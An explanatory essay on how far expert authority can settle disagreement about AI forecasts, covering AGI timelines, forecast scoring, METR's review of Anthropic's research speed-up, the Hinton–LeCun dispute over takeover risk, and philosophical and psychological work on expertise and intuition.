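# Can Expert Authority Settle Disagreement About the Future of AI and Other Technologies?

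## What do people disagree about when they forecast a technology?

Technology forecasting means predicting what a technology will be able to do, when, and with what consequences. Investors, students choosing a career, and legislators writing rules for machines that nobody has built yet all rely on it. In artificial intelligence (AI), people who know the field well give dates for the same event that are decades apart, and some think it has already happened.

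AI forecasts usually try to date the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Almost every forecaster makes that definition precise in a different way, so a predicted date means little without the definition used.

### The spread in late 2026

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (10 November 2026) wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. They mean the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the best human team in the world without any AI.

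Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI a little later. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In October 2026 he expected it within two to three years, so in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In December 2025 he had still allowed five to ten years. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes his proposed test, which is to train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

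The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), surveyed in April and May, gave a much later median date of 2050. The panel was forecasting when a commercial system would outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

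That is a high bar, and a system could match an educated person at most desk work and still fail it. Part of the gap between 2028 and 2050 therefore comes from differing definitions, but researchers also disagree when they are given the same one. In early October, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian account of the results, reports that 22.3% said such a system already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. The sample is small and may not represent the field.

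### Capability, timing, adoption and impact

A claim like "AGI will transform the world by 2030" combines four separate forecasts, and two people can agree on any one while disagreeing on the rest.

People disagree about capability, meaning what systems will be able to do, and even about what they can do now. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, based on the time a skilled person would need. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, METR's figure at 80% success was 3 hours and 6 minutes. In November, Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared benchmark figures of this kind with data that OpenAI and Google had published about AI at work inside their own companies. He calculates that AI reaches 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes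 at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upward to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests. Estimates that extend METR's benchmark to newer models are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure.

Part of that gap arises because METR measures how long tasks take a generally skilled programmer, while a specialist in the particular code can be up to ten times faster. The rest reflects disagreement over whether success on tidy tasks, which a computer can mark right or wrong, carries over to messier work.

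Forecasters disagree about timing, or when a given capability will arrive. A single forecast year usually summarizes a probability distribution. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the panel's experts give a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Quoting only 2050 leaves out the 26 years between the 25% and 75% estimates. A headline year may not be a median either. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) chose 2027 for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress from the AI Futures Project, because it was their single most likely year, though their medians were somewhat later.

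Small changes in a question's wording can move forecasts by decades. *Through a Glass Darkly*, by Scott Alexander, describes a 2016 survey of AI scientists by the researcher Katja Grace. Their median forecast was 2061 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2138 for machines that could do so in every occupation. It is hard to see how the second could come 77 years after the first. People in the field also call all such dates "timelines", which adds to the confusion. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists half a dozen events that a timeline can refer to, including the automation of AI research, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and the death of everyone.

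Adoption is how quickly people and firms put a capability to use. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over eighteen months AI's abilities had improved faster than most forecasts, including his own, while large effects on economic output and employment had not appeared, largely as he and most forecasters had expected. Someone who predicted the job market from AI's mathematics scores alone would have been wrong. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported on an earlier round of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, in which experts gave a scenario of very rapid progress a 23% chance. One of them doubted that even fast advances in AI would quickly improve the fields they affect, because "every job looks easy for those not actually doing it".

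Impact is how much good or harm a technology does. Its size and direction are separate questions, and the institute asked about each. Its experts thought the most likely outcome (35%) was that by 2040 AI would rank as a technology of the century, comparable to electricity. When asked about direction, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over twenty years, compared with 42.0% of the public.

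People who forecast similar dates for AGI can still disagree about what it will bring. Hassabis, whose date is within a year or two of the AI Futures Project's, wants to use AGI first for physics and sees no insurmountable obstacle to curing cancer. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to make a superhuman researcher safe, and they want an industry-wide pause. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026), who formerly headed safety at the US government's main AI agency, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

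The last kind of forecast is about catastrophic risk, the probability of an event that permanently disempowers humanity or kills a large share of it. Forecasters need to define their terms here as much as they do when they forecast AGI. Zvi quotes an OpenAI employee who complains that when people say humanity will no longer be "in control", some mean extinction and others mean a gradual loss of influence.

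### How to score a forecast

A probability forecast gives an event a chance between 0% and 100%. A single outcome rarely proves such a forecast wrong, since events with a 20% chance should sometimes happen. But an observer can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they gave a 70% chance should have happened.

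To estimate a probability, forecasters usually start with the base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. A simple version is Laplace's rule of succession. If an event occurred in s of n past periods, the rule gives it a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) in the next one, so an event that occurred in two of the last ten years gets 3/12, or 25%. Alexander cites an analysis in which forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting website, beat this rule comfortably across 1,373 yes-or-no questions, though by a smaller margin on the 56 about AI. For AGI itself, it is hard even to choose the comparable cases, which could be all promised inventions, all general-purpose technologies, or all earlier predictions of AGI.

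The Brier score measures a forecaster's performance. Across all questions, it averages the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

- An event given 80% that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- An event given 50% scores (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25, and it scores the same if it fails to happen.
- An event given 80% that does not happen scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

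Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily and rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance of an event is q and a forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster cannot change the second term, which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and the first term is zero only when p equals q. Shading a forecast up to sound bold, or down to sound prudent, therefore worsens the score on average.

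Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Suppose it rains in a town on 30 days out of 100. A forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but she doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Her Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21. A better forecaster says "90%" on 20 days, and it rains on 18 of them. She says "15%" on the other 80, and it rains on 12 of those. She is just as well calibrated, and her score is 0.12.

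Scoring forecasters this way requires many questions with clear outcomes, and forecasts of AGI offer few of either. Lifland and colleagues give chances from 35% to 65% that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. If it does, the member at 65% scores 0.12 and the one at 35% scores 0.42; if it does not, the scores swap. One such result is very little evidence of which of them is the better forecaster. Some forecasts are never scored. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on whether anyone can grade such predictions, examines the annual *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published in October. Benaich grades his predictions each year, and of the previous ten he counted two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. The last of his nine new predictions is "AGI 2027", with no definition.

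### Who claims to know

Most of these forecasts will not resolve for years, so people ask whom to believe instead. A person has epistemic authority when their believing something gives others reason to believe it too, as patients often assume of doctors. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues cite trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and previous forecasting successes as grounds for their forecast. Apart from the wargames, that list covers nearly everything technology forecasters appeal to.

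The most familiar appeal is to knowledge of the field. A domain expert has specialist knowledge of a subject but may not forecast it well. Trained intuition is closely related but distinct. After years of work in a field, someone senses that an approach will succeed but may be unable to say why. Extrapolation, which extends a measured past trend, depends less on who makes the forecast. Anyone with the same data can repeat the calculation, though not everyone will choose the same data or curve.

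Finally, people appeal to a forecaster's track record, which is the full set of their past forecasts scored against what happened. A list of "previous forecasting successes" is not a full track record because it leaves out the misses. Superforecasters, who owe their standing to such records, are generalists whom researchers selected for high accuracy on past questions, most of them short-term.

People inside the AI companies also claim that private information gives them an advantage. From mid-August to late October 2026, Anthropic let METR study its internal data and interview its staff. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Much of the evidence concerned models that nobody outside the company could use. In informal polls and interviews, staff working with the most capable of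 these models reported being, on average, around 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. METR wrote in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the public "must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal". METR was in effect asking the public to accept its epistemic authority.

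Anthropic also had a financial incentive to appear to be making fast progress, because it was planning to sell shares to the public later that same month, in what could be the largest offering ever. But the incentive does not explain everything the company published, since METR judged that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in its public risk report of August. A more serious limit on the insiders' advantage is that much of the redacted material, by METR's own account, had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very unsure how to put it together.

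### What it would mean to settle the matter

Settling a disagreement can mean showing who is right. For a well-defined forecast, waiting is enough to do this. By January 2028, for example, it should be fairly clear whether a superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027, but that will be too late to help anyone who had to decide in 2026 whether to support a pause.

Settling a disagreement can also mean giving everyone sufficient reason to adopt one view before the outcome is known. An epistemic authority would have to provide that reason, which is different from being right. A person can guess correctly when nobody had reason to trust them, and events to which a reliable forecaster gives an 80% chance will still fail to happen about one time in five.

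Forecasters responded differently to METR's report, which shows how hard the second kind of settling is. Lifland and colleagues named it as the biggest reason for moving their forecast to 2027. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, made only minor changes, because the companies had been saying much the same for months and he had already believed them. Naam cited the report but objected that Anthropic had withheld the most compelling evidence, and he continued to argue that progress on real work is far slower than the famous charts suggest.

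Forecasters call a question a crux if its answer would change the mind of one side in a dispute. The crux here is whether the acceleration extends beyond what METR calls "well-specified tasks" to the rest of research, which is ill-defined. METR had better access than almost any other outsider, and it acknowledged that the acceleration might stop at the well-specified tasks.

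## What makes someone an authority, and can anyone be one about the future?

METR asked the public to rely on its judgment about Anthropic, and most readers had no way of checking whether they should. Socrates raises the same problem in one of Plato's dialogues, where he wonders whether a person can tell a real doctor from an impostor. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) gave the problem its modern form in *Experts*. He counts people as experts in a domain if they have many true beliefs about it and the skills to apply those beliefs successfully to new questions. They must also meet an absolute threshold, whose location Goldman admits is very vague, so being slightly better informed than a badly misinformed public is not enough.

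If experts must hold true beliefs, it is hard to tell who is an expert on the future of AI. Goldman separates a field's primary questions, which its researchers most want to answer, from secondary questions about the existing evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. Whether AI will escape human control is a primary question. A researcher who knows every paper on the subject but has the wrong answer is an expert only in what Goldman calls a weak sense. If two researchers give opposite answers to the primary questions, at most one of them is an expert in the strong sense, and nobody will know which until the outcome is clear.

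Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, sets a lower standard. An expert needs enough of the relevant evidence to answer a field's questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret it. By this standard, Isaac Newton was an expert on the physics of his day, although many of his views were mistaken, and two researchers who disagree about AI could both be experts. An expert can also conclude that a question is still open, and that may be the expert answer about AI several decades ahead.

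Part of the confusion is that people want experts for two different jobs, answering laypeople's questions and advancing a field. Croce, in *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, argues that only the ability to advance the field makes someone an expert. By that standard, an eminent AI researcher is an expert in machine learning even if she gives a legislator bad advice about 2040. Croce also rejects the idea that having few false beliefs is a mark of expertise. A herbalist who suspends judgment on an experimental cancer drug has fewer false beliefs about it than the oncologists who are testing it. Similarly, a pundit who never commits to a date for AGI avoids being wrong about the date, but that doesn't make him an expert.

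Authority, unlike expertise, depends on who is listening. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) defines expertise as crossing an absolute threshold, and authority as a relation between a better-placed source and a particular person. METR could therefore be an authority on Anthropic's progress for a newspaper reader but not for an Anthropic engineer.

### Choosing between two experts

Goldman asks whether someone who remains a novice can have good reason to trust one expert over a rival. Similarly, jurors didn't see the crime, but they can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence for judging experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

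Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun are a hard test case for expert authority. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Hinton fears that AI systems will become more intelligent than people and take control from them, while LeCun thinks this fear is misplaced.

Their credentials are nearly equal. Hinton also has a Nobel Prize in physics, but it honours his work on neural networks, not his judgment about where they lead. Goldman points out that a credential is a form of agreement by other experts, who certify that its holder has mastered the methods and basic facts of a discipline. Experts have no comparable way yet to certify that someone is right about an AI takeover.

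Hinton argues that more control helps with almost any goal, so a capable system would tend to seek it. LeCun replies that the urge to dominate comes from the evolution of social animals, not from intelligence, and that engineers can build systems that stay subordinate. Both men use ordinary language, so a layperson can understand their claims but cannot tell which would hold for a machine that nobody has built. Goldman calls such statements epistemically esoteric.

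Goldman suggests that a novice can judge experts indirectly, by how they debate. If one debater rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, the novice can infer that the first probably knows more. Goldman warns, though, that quick, smooth answers may only show good coaching. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, goes further and expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts can debate too. Hinton and LeCun each have a reply to the other's main point, so a novice can learn little from this method about which of them knows more.

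Interests separate LeCun and Hinton somewhat. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. LeCun worked at Meta for more than a decade and then founded an AI company. Hinton left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. If a novice knew nothing else, Goldman's rule would favour Hinton. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) argues that the whole industry has such an interest, because careers and stock options depend on AI development continuing unobstructed.

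This evidence is weak, however. A financial interest is a reason to discount what someone says, but it doesn't show that the claim is false or that the speaker would say something different without it. Goldman also warns that a whole research community may exaggerate its evidence to attract funding. Researchers whose grants depend on AI being dangerous face the same temptation.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence for judging experts. He gives the example of a solar eclipse predicted for Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could not check that prediction, but anyone there on the day will be able to. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something others don't, especially when there are many possible answers. For example, nobody could land a spacecraft on the moon by guessing the sequence of steps.

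The evidence on how well Hinton and LeCun predict is patchy. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. Hospitals still needed radiologists long after that. In 2022 LeCun said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and chatbots were soon answering such questions correctly. These two well-known mistakes are too few to judge either man's predictions by, and neither concerns an AI takeover. The two men disagree about whether a takeover will happen, which is still unsettled. Since that question has only two answers, either man could be right by luck.

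### When agreement adds nothing

Bengio shares Hinton's worry, which makes it two laureates against one. A novice might side with the majority, but whether Bengio's agreement adds any support depends on how he came to agree.

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers provide no more evidence than the guru alone, even though each of them is exactly as reliable as he is. To show why, he uses Bayes' rule, which says how far evidence should change a belief. What matters is how much more likely the evidence is if a hypothesis H is true than if it is false. When an expert X believes H, that ratio is

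P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false).

When a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice multiplies this by another ratio:

P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if H is false).

Suppose the novice starts at 50%, and X has a 60% chance of believing H if it is true and a 30% chance if it is false. Learning that X believes H doubles the odds, which raises the novice's probability to 67%. If Y is equally reliable and reached the same view independently, the odds double again and the probability rises to 80%. If Y simply copies X, his agreement is equally likely whether H is true or false, so the probability stays at 67%. The same is true if Y occasionally thinks for himself but is 80% likely to agree with X either way. Most colleagues fall between copying and full independence. If Y would agree 90% of the time when H is true and 75% of the time when it is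 false, the novice's probability should rise only to 71%.

Anything that would lead experts to agree even if they were wrong brings that second ratio closer to 1. Shared training can do this, since students who learn the same false assumption from their teachers will make the same mistake. So can shared data. If ten forecasters extend the same METR chart, a flaw in METR's tasks misleads all ten. Colleagues at one company often see the same private evidence and have the same financial reasons to read it optimistically.

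Experts' agreement can count even when they rely on each other's work. Goldman describes someone who listens to a colleague's reasons, looks for flaws that the colleague missed, and agrees only after failing to find any. Lifland and colleagues, who relied on METR's report, add support for its conclusion to the extent that they would have noticed if it was wrong, but Anthropic's redactions made mistakes harder to notice.

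The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice with no evidence either way could fairly assume that experts are independent. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field often take ideas from the same third person. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun belong to one small research community, and LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory early in his career. LeCun's dissent shows that this background does not determine a researcher's opinion on risk, so Bengio's agreement with Hinton is some evidence. But it is weaker evidence than the agreement of an equally capable person with a different background, and a two-to-one majority is no reason to think Hinton and Bengio are right.

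### Does it take an expert to judge an expert?

Levy accepts that Goldman's criteria are marks of a reliable expert, but he objects that a novice cannot apply them to an ongoing dispute without the expertise the criteria were supposed to replace.

Laypeople find it hard to judge whether experts think independently. Scientists have to depend on one another. Many papers have hundreds of authors who cannot repeat each other's work, and biologists accept parts of evolutionary theory on trust. The healthy amount of deference varies by field, and only someone who knows a field well can tell when there is too much. Climate contrarians exploit this by accusing climate scientists of groupthink, which a layperson cannot easily rule out.

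Levy thinks the other criteria fail in a similar way. Contrarians can point to impressive credentials, including those of Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, and can say that climate scientists depend on grants. Even past outcomes can be in dispute. Researchers have linked the 2008 recession to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in wealthy countries, yet other evidence suggests that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions. If specialists cannot agree on what happened, novices can hardly judge whose predictions were right.

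AI forecasts have the same weakness. Some researchers in the Cybernews poll said that AGI, as the poll defined it, already existed. They would count a prediction of AGI for 2026 as correct, but most of their colleagues would not.

Levy concludes that people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust the professors they appoint, just as someone who trusts a contrarian institute will trust its fellows. Both are checking credentials, but this helps only if their trust was well placed to begin with. Levy would improve the signals novices receive rather than teach them to check harder. Societies developed trade associations and stock exchanges when buyers and sellers could no longer rely on personal reputation, and he thinks knowledge now needs something equivalent.

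Levy's argument is weaker against forecasting than against climate science. He concedes that some records are easy for anyone to read, but adds that disputes tend not to last when such records exist. Forecasting is an exception, because people can still disagree about 2040 when the record for 2025 is clear. When forecasters fix in advance exactly what will count as a correct answer, a novice can read their scores without knowing anything about AI. Levy's objection still applies fully to questions like the one dividing Hinton and LeCun, where no score exists.

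### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

A novice who finds someone more reliable than herself still has to decide what to do with her own opinion. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski thinks she should set it aside. *Epistemic Authority*, Baril's review of Zagzebski's 2012 book of the same name, explains that an authority's belief gives the novice a reason that replaces her other reasons rather than adding to them. Zagzebski calls this preemption. The novice doesn't forget her own reasons, but she stops counting them, much as a driver stops at a red light without considering how late he is. She may defer in this way if she conscientiously judges that the beliefs she forms by deferring will hold up better on reflection than those she would form by working the matter out herself.

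The main argument for preemption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. If a novice gives an authority's opinion extra weight but sometimes overrules it, she makes mistakes at the authority's rate when she follows it and at her own higher rate when she overrules it. She can therefore match the authority's accuracy only by deferring completely.

Zagzebski also describes an experiment in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, and subjects predict the next flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green on about 75% of trials, so they are right only about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

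Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, replies that none of this requires anyone to set their reasons aside. A person who treats the authority's word as one very strong piece of evidence would also choose green every time. She would do better than the rats if she followed the authority except when she knew from her other evidence that it was wrong. Zagzebski grants that a patient should not obey a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, because the patient is surer that the dose is absurd than that the doctor is an authority. Lackey considers that comparison a case of weighing evidence. She also worries that preemption would make it rational for a cult member to believe whatever the leader teaches, if the cult had shaped the member's idea of careful reflection.

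Lackey would treat experts as advisers, as a jury does. Jurors hear experts from both sides and weigh their testimony with the rest of the evidence, without being told that any expert's word is final. An adviser has to be able to explain her conclusions and answer challenges, while an authority could simply appeal to her authority. One objection is that many novices know too little to weigh what experts say. Lackey answers that they may still have evidence about an expert's reliability, which can be strong enough to make them defer almost completely.

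The two views differ most clearly when experts disagree widely. If Hinton and LeCun were both authorities in Zagzebski's sense, a novice would have two contradictory reasons, each meant to replace her own, and she could not weigh them against each other without giving up preemption. On Lackey's view, she has gained evidence, because she has heard two sets of arguments. Lange, writing about when people should defer to an AI system, proposes a middle position that also suits human forecasters. People should defer by default but stop when the question lies outside the source's proven domain, when the source shows bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable source disagrees, or when they have evidence that the source probably missed. On the risk of an AI takeover, both Hinton and LeCun fail at least two of those tests, since neither has a proven record on the question and they disagree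 with each other.

Wide disagreement might mean that there are no experts to consult. If two people regard each other as equally likely to be right, neither has good reason to prefer their own answer, so neither knows that it is correct. On many accounts, an expert must have knowledge. Lackey replies that the two may still know the answers to secondary questions, such as what the evidence is. She also thinks that being reliable could be enough to make someone an expert, as with a doctor who makes excellent diagnoses but is too modest to believe them. Identifying who is reliable is harder. Sarah McGrath, a philosopher whom Lackey quotes, says that this is easiest when there is an independent check that is not itself in dispute, and ethics has none. Forecasts can be checked against what happens, but for long-range questions the outcome comes late.

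Lackey suggests judging advisers by qualities that a novice can see, such as clarity, open-mindedness and the ability to explain a problem. Those qualities would help a legislator understand what Hinton and LeCun disagree about, but not which of them is right, since a clear and open-minded person can be wrong about the future. Levy would add that weighing their arguments also takes expertise. Lackey's model is still a better guide for a novice facing a divided field than Zagzebski's, which includes no instruction for that situation. Under Lackey's model, the novice should stay uncertain and keep listening.

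### Experts outside their own field

Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace, and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers tested his claims and found no such effects. Ballantyne calls this epistemic trespassing, which means passing judgment in a field where one lacks the necessary evidence or skills. He objects to experts holding confident opinions about questions outside their own field, but not to their investigating those questions.

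It is easy to trespass by accident because many questions belong to several fields. Ballantyne calls these hybridized questions. Explaining the extinction that ended the Cretaceous period, for example, requires palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography, and few people are expert in all four.

Most questions about AI's effects on society involve more than one field. Hinton's forecast about radiologists depended partly on whether software could learn to read scans, which is a question in his own field. It also depended on what else radiologists do, who is liable for a missed tumour, and whether hospitals order more scans when each one becomes cheaper. Those are questions for doctors, lawyers and economists. A machine-learning researcher has relevant expertise when predicting what AI will be able to do, but probably goes beyond it when predicting unemployment from the same evidence.

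Experts on catastrophic risk are harder to identify. Yampolskiy, who argues that the danger is serious, says that AI developers who dismiss it are the wrong experts. Knowing all about cement, he says, does not qualify someone to decide where a building's emergency exits should go. If he is right, his objection applies to Hinton as much as to LeCun, since both became known for building AI, not for studying its safety.

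It is also unclear who the right experts would be. Yampolskiy points to a consensus among AI safety researchers, but he acknowledges that superintelligent systems do not exist yet, so nobody can test how safe they are. People who think the risk is negligible have little reason to enter the field, so its members would probably agree that the risk is serious whether or not it was. By Goldman's calculation, such agreement adds little evidence.

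It is still reasonable to listen to machine-learning researchers, because whether an AI system could escape human control depends partly on how training shapes its behaviour, and they know more about that than anyone else. Levy similarly argues that climate science relies so heavily on physics that being a physicist doesn't make someone an outsider. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley argue that people who judge outside their field have relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognized. They add that such people must also know how and to whom they should defer. A machine-learning researcher who meets this condition would take economists seriously on employment and security specialists seriously on how attackers behave.

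Some experts learn the other field they need to judge a question. When neuroscientists claimed to have shown that free will is an illusion, the philosopher Al Mele learned enough of their science to assess the claim, though Ballantyne says that few on either side have done the same. No one has yet mastered every field that bears on the risk of an AI takeover, so anyone who gives a confident answer is trespassing on a field they haven't mastered. A novice who learns this about Hinton has reason to be less sure of both him and LeCun, but no reason to switch to LeCun.

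## When can an expert's intuition about technology be trusted?

Experts often cannot explain an intuition, so a listener has no argument to check and can only ask whether the expert ever had the chance to develop reliable intuitions. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein worked out how to answer that question in their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Klein had studied firefighters and admired their snap judgments, while Kahneman had spent decades documenting the mistakes of confident professionals. They reported that they had expected to disagree on many points but agreed on most.

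The fire commanders Klein studied rarely compared options. They usually thought of one plan, ran through it in their heads, and used it unless they saw a flaw. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections in babies before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found a set of cues the nurses relied on, some of which were missing from the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

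An early failure shaped Kahneman's view of intuition. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt that he understood each new candidate. He called this the illusion of validity.

### Stable regularities and prompt feedback

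A good intuition and a bad one feel the same to the person who has them. Kahneman and Klein adopt the view of the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon that intuition is simply recognition. A cue in the situation brings an answer to mind from memory, so a nurse recognizes a sick baby in much the same way as a child recognizes a dog.

Recognition becomes reliable only under two conditions. What a person can observe must be consistently connected with what happens next, and the person must have practised for a long time with quick, clear feedback. A burning building probably gives some sign that it is about to collapse, and an experienced fire commander has seen many fires. A share price gives no comparable sign of where it is heading, because traders would already have acted on any public information about that. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since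 the 1990s that expert judgment is real but develops only under particular conditions.

Regularities do not have to hold every time for an expert to learn from them. Good poker players lose many hands, but their skill still shows over time. Misleading feedback damages intuition more than chance does. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, so he gave them the disease, and each new case made him more confident in his judgment.

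Confidence is a poor guide to whether an expert meets these conditions. People tend to feel confident when their information fits together well, even if it is flimsy and repetitive. An expert who writes a detailed story about AI in 2030 can therefore come to believe it because its parts fit together, whether or not it is accurate.

### Weather forecasters and technology forecasters

The psychologist James Shanteau had already compared professions in *Competence in Experts* (1992). He found evidence of expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and insurance analysts, among others. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Shanteau then looked for features of their tasks that might explain the difference. The table compares the main features with those of predicting when AGI will arrive.

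| Feature | Where experts do well | Where experts do poorly | Dating AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of judgment | Static things | Changing things and human behaviour | A changing technology, and the choices of firms and governments |
| Predictability | Higher | Lower | Unknown |
| Repetition | Similar cases recur | Each case is unique | Unique |
| Feedback | Available | Unavailable | Years or decades late |
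| Analysis | Objective methods exist | Only subjective judgment is possible | Some parts are measurable |

These tendencies have exceptions. The weather changes constantly, but Bach's *In Defence of Armchair Expertise* lists meteorology with chess and livestock judging among the fields where experts consistently beat novices. A meteorologist who gives a chance of rain every morning can score about 3,650 forecasts in ten years, each within a day. Someone who predicts technology twenty years ahead can complete only two rounds of forecasting and scoring in a forty-year career. By the second round, the technology may have changed too much for the lessons of the first to apply.

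Even skilled professionals are good at only some of their tasks. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail, and auditors judge accounts receivable better than signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, and they think it is normal.

AI researchers probably have skilled intuition about their own experiments. An engineer who trains models often learns within days or weeks whether a change has helped, and she may do this hundreds of times. Her sense of which experiment to try next, which people in the field call research taste, could be a well-trained intuition. But she has never seen a company reach AGI, and her experiments give her no feedback on predictions about it. Kahneman and Klein warn that professionals build confidence on short-term judgments, where they get ample feedback, and carry it over to long-term ones, where they get very little.

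Bach thinks people conclude too much from a lack of feedback. Philosophers can rarely check their theories against the world, but he argues that a theory's simplicity, or its power to explain many things at once, can partly substitute for a direct check. This defence may not help a technology forecaster who has an elegant theory of progress. Bach himself counts long-term political forecasting among the fields where experts generally fail to outperform novices, even though political experts have plenty of theories.

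### Tetlock's political experts

The best-known evidence on that failure comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). From the 1980s until 2003, he collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. A typical question offered three possible futures, such as a country's economic growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same. The experts gave each future a probability, with the three adding up to 100%. They gave more than 82,000 probabilities in all, some about their own specialities and some about regions they did not study.

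Tetlock compared experts' forecasts with those of several other methods. The simplest gave each of three possible outcomes an equal chance, which he likened to a chimpanzee throwing darts. Other simple rules used the base rate or assumed that the latest trend would continue, and he also tested formal statistical models. The average expert did about as well as the equal-chance method and worse than the other simple rules, and the statistical models outperformed the experts by a wider margin. Specialists were no more accurate in their own field than well-informed professionals from other fields.

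Tetlock grouped the experts by how they thought, using two labels borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explain most things with one big idea and state their conclusions confidently. "Foxes" draw on many ideas, notice exceptions and change their minds more readily. Foxes were better calibrated and better at separating events that would happen from those that would not, but they still forecast less accurately than the statistical models. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range questions within their own speciality, perhaps because they knew enough to build a persuasive case for what they already believed.

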